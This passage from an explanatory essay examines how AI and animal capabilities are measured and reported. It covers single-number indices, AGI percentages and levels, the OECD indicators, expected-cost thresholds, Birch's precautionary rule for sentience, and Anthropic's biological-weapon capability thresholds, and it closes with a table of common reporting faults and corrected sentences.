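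The case for the index is that models rank similarly on most benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, with 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different ones. But Epoch AI warns that correlations are higher when the benchmarks cover models with a wide range of release dates, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. This helps explain why METR's time horizons correlate strongly with scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, even though current models differ in which of the two they are better at.

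The ADeLe Team objects to scales that depend on the models tested, and also argues that one dimension can't explain or predict as much as several. Anchoring two models fixes the zero and the unit, but adding new benchmarks can still change the spacing and order of the other models. The choice of benchmarks also implicitly determines how much each ability counts. If Epoch AI added ten coding benchmarks, models that are unusually good at coding would tend to rise.

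The index is also a poor way to compare models with people. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, while others are the reverse, so no single order of difficulty fits both.

### A percentage of general intelligence

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues gave AI systems a percentage score for general intelligence. They defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that has all the mental abilities of a well-educated adult and is at least as skilled in each. The score gives 10% to each of ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll scheme: general knowledge, reading and writing, maths, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed.

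"A Definition of AGI" gives GPT-4 (2023) a score of 27% and GPT-5 (2025) 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for maths and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. It scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so the claim that it is more capable doesn't depend on how the abilities are weighted.

GPT-5's overall score of 57% depends on how the abilities are weighted. If storing memories counted twice as much as each of the other abilities, the score would be 52%, and if it were left out, 63%. A geometric mean would be 0%, because GPT-5 scores zero for storing memories. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to emphasise breadth, but they acknowledge that adding up the scores can hide a serious weakness. A system with 90% overall and zero for storing memories, they point out, would have a kind of amnesia.

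The ADeLe Team argues that the percentage has limited power to explain or predict success on new tasks because it isn't based on general scales of how much ability a task demands. Another weakness is that the list of abilities comes from tests of people. In 2007 Legg and Hutter objected to using collections of human tests for this purpose, because a machine could get a respectable IQ score with a separate program for each type of question and be nearly useless at anything else. That is less likely for a language model, which handles many kinds of task, but specialised training can still raise a test score without improving the broader ability.

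A percentage of AGI can also be misread as a measure of how much work remains. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 after about two years, but this doesn't imply that the remaining 43 points will take about three, because giving a system a reliable long-term memory may be much easier or harder than improving its maths was.

### What a single number is good for

A single number is most useful when its purpose determines how much each ability should count. A company whose work is 70% translation and 30% scheduling can sensibly choose a system by an average weighted in those shares, if strength in one task can make up for weakness in the other. If the company needs both to work, the lower of the two levels is a better summary.

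An index is also convenient for following progress over many years or making a first selection from hundreds of models, and it loses little information when used to predict results across a whole leaderboard. Zhu tested this on economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work, by predicting each benchmark's scores from the other eleven. A simple average explained 77% of the variance, and a version with three factors explained 81%. With a different type of prediction program, the average did better.

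A single number is less informative about particular tasks. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found a general factor among 156 models, but leading models still failed at some simple tasks. In one, the solver opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes it has already ruled out. On the easy version with pictures, eleven people averaged 0.96 out of 1 without seeing a record of their moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 even with such a record, and its results varied widely between identical runs.

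A single number is also a poor way to choose between models of similar age and overall ability, because they differ mostly in their profiles. Maimon and colleagues compare two models rated 1322 and 1316 on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the first should win about 51% of votes between the two. Their profiles across the eight factors were very different, so one would be clearly better than the other for many jobs.

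## Stating the result and using it for yes-or-no decisions

Anyone choosing between two models by their profiles needs to know where each figure came from. A full statement of a result gives the system and its boundary, the purpose, the kind of ability, the unit, the level and its uncertainty, the tasks and conditions of the test, any evidence of how the system did the tasks, and what the researchers did not test. If the evidence doesn't supply one of these, the entry should be left visibly blank. Otherwise readers may assume that someone investigated the question and found a reassuring answer.

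The table below applies this form to the amoeba and the dogs from earlier sections, and to Claude Mythos 5.1, a language model from September 2026. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), specialists in biological and chemical defence worked out catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 0 means it adds nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, a 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 means it offers rare insights like those of a world-leading expert.

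| | Amoeba following a chemical | Dog tracking hidden food | Claude Mythos 5.1 in biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | One starved *Dictyostelium* cell | A dog, without the distracting container | An earlier snapshot without safeguards, with web search and research tools |
| Purpose | Comparing its search with blind wandering | Finding out whether dogs keep track of food they can't see | Deciding which safeguards the model needs |
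| Kind of ability | Finding the source of cyclic AMP | Finding food after its box has moved | Helping experts plan a biological weapon |
| Unit | Search efficiency, K | Share of correct choices between two boxes | Experts' ratings, 0 to 4 |
| Level | 1.2 to 1.4 | 82% after a quarter turn in view, 53% behind a screen | Median of 2 |
| Uncertainty | 0.9 to 3.5, depending on the blind search assumed | | |
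| Tasks and conditions | A source 100 micrometres away in an open dish | Two boxes on a turning beam | Scenarios that experts developed with the model |
| Process | Fits random movement plus a steady force | Smell and the experimenter's face can't explain the successes | Tends to return to the same design however people prompt it |
| Not tested | The same search with obstacles | Whether the dog expects food or just follows the box | Laboratory work |

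The two blanks for uncertainty matter. If the dogs' 82% came from 100 independent choices, its standard error would be about 4 points. But choices by the same dog aren't independent, so the figure could be much less certain if only a few dogs took part.

Two of the three chemistry experts rated the language model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, a 3, and the third found it almost useless, a 0. The median is 3, which hides the low rating. The mean is 2, but a mean assumes equal steps between the ratings, and the rubric only puts them in order.

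### Two published schemes

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, use nine scales with five levels each. Three cover seeing and moving (vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence). The other six cover language; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; metacognition and critical thinking; and knowledge, learning and memory. According to CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills*, level 1 covers tasks widely considered solved by AI, and level 5 means that AI performs as well as humans in real-world settings.

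Experts assign the levels by comparing the written description of each with benchmark results, formal tests and their own judgement. The OECD had 32 experts write the technical chapters and another 25 review them. For language, the reviewers sampled half of the roughly 40 task types researchers usually divide the field into.

OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* puts the most advanced systems at level 3 for knowledge, learning and memory; language; creativity; and vision, and at level 2 for the other five abilities. Experts finalised these ratings in November 2024, a month before o3's results on ARC-AGI-1, so the ratings are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. They also cover every type of AI together, including narrow programs, so a 3 for language and a 3 for vision don't show that any one system has both.

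The OECD acknowledges that a system's language level may change when researchers make the standard tasks harder. A system could then drop from level 3 to level 2 without getting worse at anything. The OECD has since compared the indicators with the requirements of different occupations, as Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports. If that comparison relies on the 2024 ratings, it will exaggerate the gap between current AI and many jobs.

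*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies systems on a grid of performance and generality. It assigns each system a performance level and labels it either narrow or general.

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
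| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The chess program Stockfish is superhuman but narrow, while Morris and colleagues put the ChatGPT of 2023 at the emerging level of general AI. To reach a given level of general AI, a system has to perform at that level on most cognitive tasks, but not necessarily all.

A system's rating can depend on how "most" is defined. Suppose a system's percentiles among skilled adults on ten tasks are 95, 95, 93, 92, 91, 60, 55, 30, 20 and 10. It reaches the 50th percentile on seven tasks, so it is competent if "most" means more than half, but only emerging if "most" means at least eight in ten. Under the looser definition, raising the 60 to a 90 would make it an expert, even though it would still be worse than most skilled adults at three of the tasks.

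The result also depends on the reference group. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, defends the comparison with skilled people because employers hire specialists for most jobs. He notes that even the paper's 2025 update left current systems at "emerging". That rating is now old, and the paper has no fixed set of tests that others could use to produce a new one. The follow-up framework by Burnell and colleagues proposes such tests but compares systems with adults in general. Because the reference groups differ, a percentile from one scheme can't be used to assign a level in the other.

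The OECD's separate scales are more useful for matching AI to a job, because they show a weakness in manipulation alongside a strength in language. The grid is easier to remember, but its general column, like any single number, can hide that weakness.

### Where to draw the line

A law either covers an animal or doesn't, and a company either releases a model or holds it back. Whoever decides can make two mistakes. A *miss* is failing to act when the system has the ability in question, and a *false alarm* is acting when it doesn't. Let *M* and *F* be the costs of these mistakes and *p* the probability that the system has the ability. If correct decisions cost nothing, then

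expected cost of not acting = *p* × *M*

expected cost of acting = (1 − *p*) × *F*

Acting is cheaper when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a probability of 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Let a false alarm count as a loss of 1. At a probability of 20%, the expected loss is 1.8 from not acting and 0.8 from acting. At 5%, the expected losses are 0.45 and 0.95, so it is better not to act.

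To use this rule, the decision-maker must convert a measured level into a probability. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at level 4 of some ability, and a test puts it at 3.5 with a standard error of 0.5. If we had no prior reason to expect one nearby level more than another, the chance that its true level is above 4 is about 16%. A regulator with a 10% threshold should then act, even though the best estimate is below 4. If a better test gave the same estimate with a standard error of 0.2, the chance would fall to 0.6%, and the regulator could wait. A developer can therefore avoid unnecessary restrictions by paying for a more precise test. But the standard error measures only random error, so if the test misses part of the model's ability, both probabilities are too low.

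The threshold also depends on how well the action works. If the action prevents only half the harm of a miss, the threshold rises from 10% to 18%.

A harder problem is that people disagree about how bad each kind of error is. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%, and if it is a million times as bad, almost any suspicion is enough to act on. The formula can't settle this disagreement, but it separates it from disagreement about the evidence. Two people who both put the probability at 5% can still want different laws because they weigh the errors differently.

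### Birch's rule for animal sentience

The philosopher Jonathan Birch proposed a rule for making yes-or-no decisions about *sentience*, the capacity to have feelings such as pain. Sentience isn't a kind of intelligence, but lawmakers have the same difficulty with it, because the evidence comes in degrees and the law must either include an animal or exclude it.

Birch (2017), in *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle*, wanted to make "give the animal the benefit of the doubt" precise enough to apply, so he divided it into a rule about evidence and a rule about action. Under the first rule, the evidence is sufficient for a whole order of animals, such as the one that contains crabs and lobsters, if sound experiments find at least one credible indicator of sentience in at least one species of that order. One such indicator would be an injured animal seeking out a painkiller. Under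 the second, animal protection law should aim to cover every order that meets this standard.

Birch's rule doesn't require estimating a probability, but setting such a low bar makes most sense if misses do much more harm than false alarms. In *Justifying the precautionary principle with expected net-welfare maximization*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (2017) links precaution to expected gains and losses in welfare, which is close to the calculation above.

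Whether one indicator is enough depends on how often animals without sentience would show it. Seth and Dienes (2017), in *The value of Bayesian statistics for assessing credible evidence of animal sentience*, recommend using a *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more likely a result is if the animal is sentient than if it isn't. Suppose we start with a 2% probability that an order is sentient, or odds of 1 to 49. If 80% of sentient orders would show the indicator but only 10% of others would, the Bayes factor is 8. The odds become 8 to 49, a probability of 14%, which is above a 10% threshold. If 40% of the others would show it, the factor is 2 and the probability rises only to 4%. A statistically significant experiment can establish that animals behave in a certain way without establishing that only sentient animals would.

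The biologist Culum Brown, in *A risk assessment and phylogenetic approach*, added risk assessment and evolutionary relationships. Birch (2017), in *Refining the precautionary framework*, accepted that the law could extend protection from orders with credible indicators of sentience to their relatives. For example, if one order has a 60% chance of being sentient, and a related order has a 50% chance of being sentient if the first is, the second has at least a 30% chance before anyone has tested it.

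In response to Brown, Jon Mallatt and Michael Woodruff, Birch also changed the rule about action so that a single credible indicator may sometimes justify urgent research instead of immediate protection. In the example with losses of 9 and 1 and a 20% probability of sentience, protecting the animals at once has an expected loss of 0.8. Suppose a study would settle the question but add a loss of 0.1. If sentient animals would suffer 2 units of harm in the meantime, the expected loss from waiting for the study is 0.1 + 0.2 × 2, or 0.5, so the study should come first. If they would suffer 5 units, the expected loss is 1.1 and protection should come first. Few studies would settle the question completely, so this calculation favours research too much, but it supports the amendment in principle.

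In 2021 Birch and colleagues used eight criteria to review the evidence of sentience in octopuses, crabs and their relatives, and graded its strength by how many criteria each group met. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022 covers all cephalopods and decapods. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025), in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, note that such recommendations usually rely on evidence from a few species, while lawmakers often apply them to a whole class of animals for the sake of precedent, consistency and simplicity. Applying them this broadly may be sensible law, but a report of the evidence should still name the species tested.

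### A model below the threshold

Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people who have basic technical training make or obtain a known weapon and use it. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its latest model had not crossed CB-2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to one model. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for approved organisations. A judgement about what the model can do therefore applies to both, but what a member of the public can do with it also depends on Fable's safeguards.

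In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but wanted to know what result would have changed it. Graders estimated that teams using Mythos 5.2 produced work that would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. No team's plan has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Without a stated limit for either figure, outsiders can't tell how close the model is to the threshold. The definition of the threshold has also changed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz objected that the August 2026 version covers only a model's ability to substitute for scarce experts and leaves out other ways it might help create a new weapon.

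Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would reveal a sudden jump before it happened. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures, and this could improve results abruptly. Suppose a project has five stages that must all succeed, and a model has a 90% chance at each of the first four but only 5% at the fifth, which requires good judgement. Its chance of completing the project is 0.9⁴ × 0.05, or about 3%. If the next version reaches 99% on each of the first four, that chance rises only to about 5%. If someone then finds a way to raise the fifth to 80%, it jumps to about 77%.

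Separate scores for the five stages would show that only one weakness was left, but not how long it would last. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* similarly proposes setting warning levels between the main thresholds according to how many bottlenecks a model has removed. This seems a better response to Mowshowitz's doubt than a more precise score for the whole task.

The improvement could also come from outside the model, as it did when a different harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the September model probably fell short of CB-2, but estimates that people had two to ten times the model's resources on one test of designing RNA sequences. The review also objects that the judgement relied on few experts, perhaps fewer than ten, and that no outside group checked it. A test with more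 computing power and better tools would give earlier warning of what users might achieve.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but still restricted access to its abilities in sensitive areas of biology. If failing to restrict a model that had crossed the threshold were a thousand times as harmful as restricting one unnecessarily, the restriction would be justified whenever the probability that the model had crossed it was above about 0.1%. The evidence from a few experts can't rule out a probability that small.

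### Common faults and how to correct them

Most faults in reported results come from leaving out one part of the full statement, and a few extra words usually put it back.

| Fault | Faulty sentence | Corrected sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The boundary is missing | GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. | GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% with a harness that preserves its reasoning and 62.7% with the standard one. |
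| A failed test becomes a missing ability | Flatworms can't learn. | Planarians showed no sign of conditioning in any of four procedures. |
| One animal stands for a species | Belugas recognise themselves in mirrors. | One of two belugas passed one mark test in a series. |
| The kind of task and success rate are missing | AI can do 27 hours of work. | The best public models complete about half of software tasks with checkable answers that take skilled people 27 hours. |
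| A percentage on a scale with no true zero | GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. | GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the Epoch Capabilities Index. |
| An average hides opposite strengths | Chimpanzees and small children are equally good at physical tasks. | Their averages are equal, but chimpanzees were better with a stick and children at finding a reward by its noise. |
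| One explanation gets all the credit | Kea compare proportions. | Six kea chose as they would if they compared proportions, but subtracting one colour from the other would give the same choices. |
| The date is missing | AI is at level 3 for language. | The OECD's experts put the most advanced systems of November 2024 at level 3 of 5 for language. |
| "Below the threshold" becomes "safe" | Claude Mythos 5.1 poses no biological risk. | Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 can't replace the rare experts needed for a new weapon, but treats it as able to help people with basic training make a known one. |
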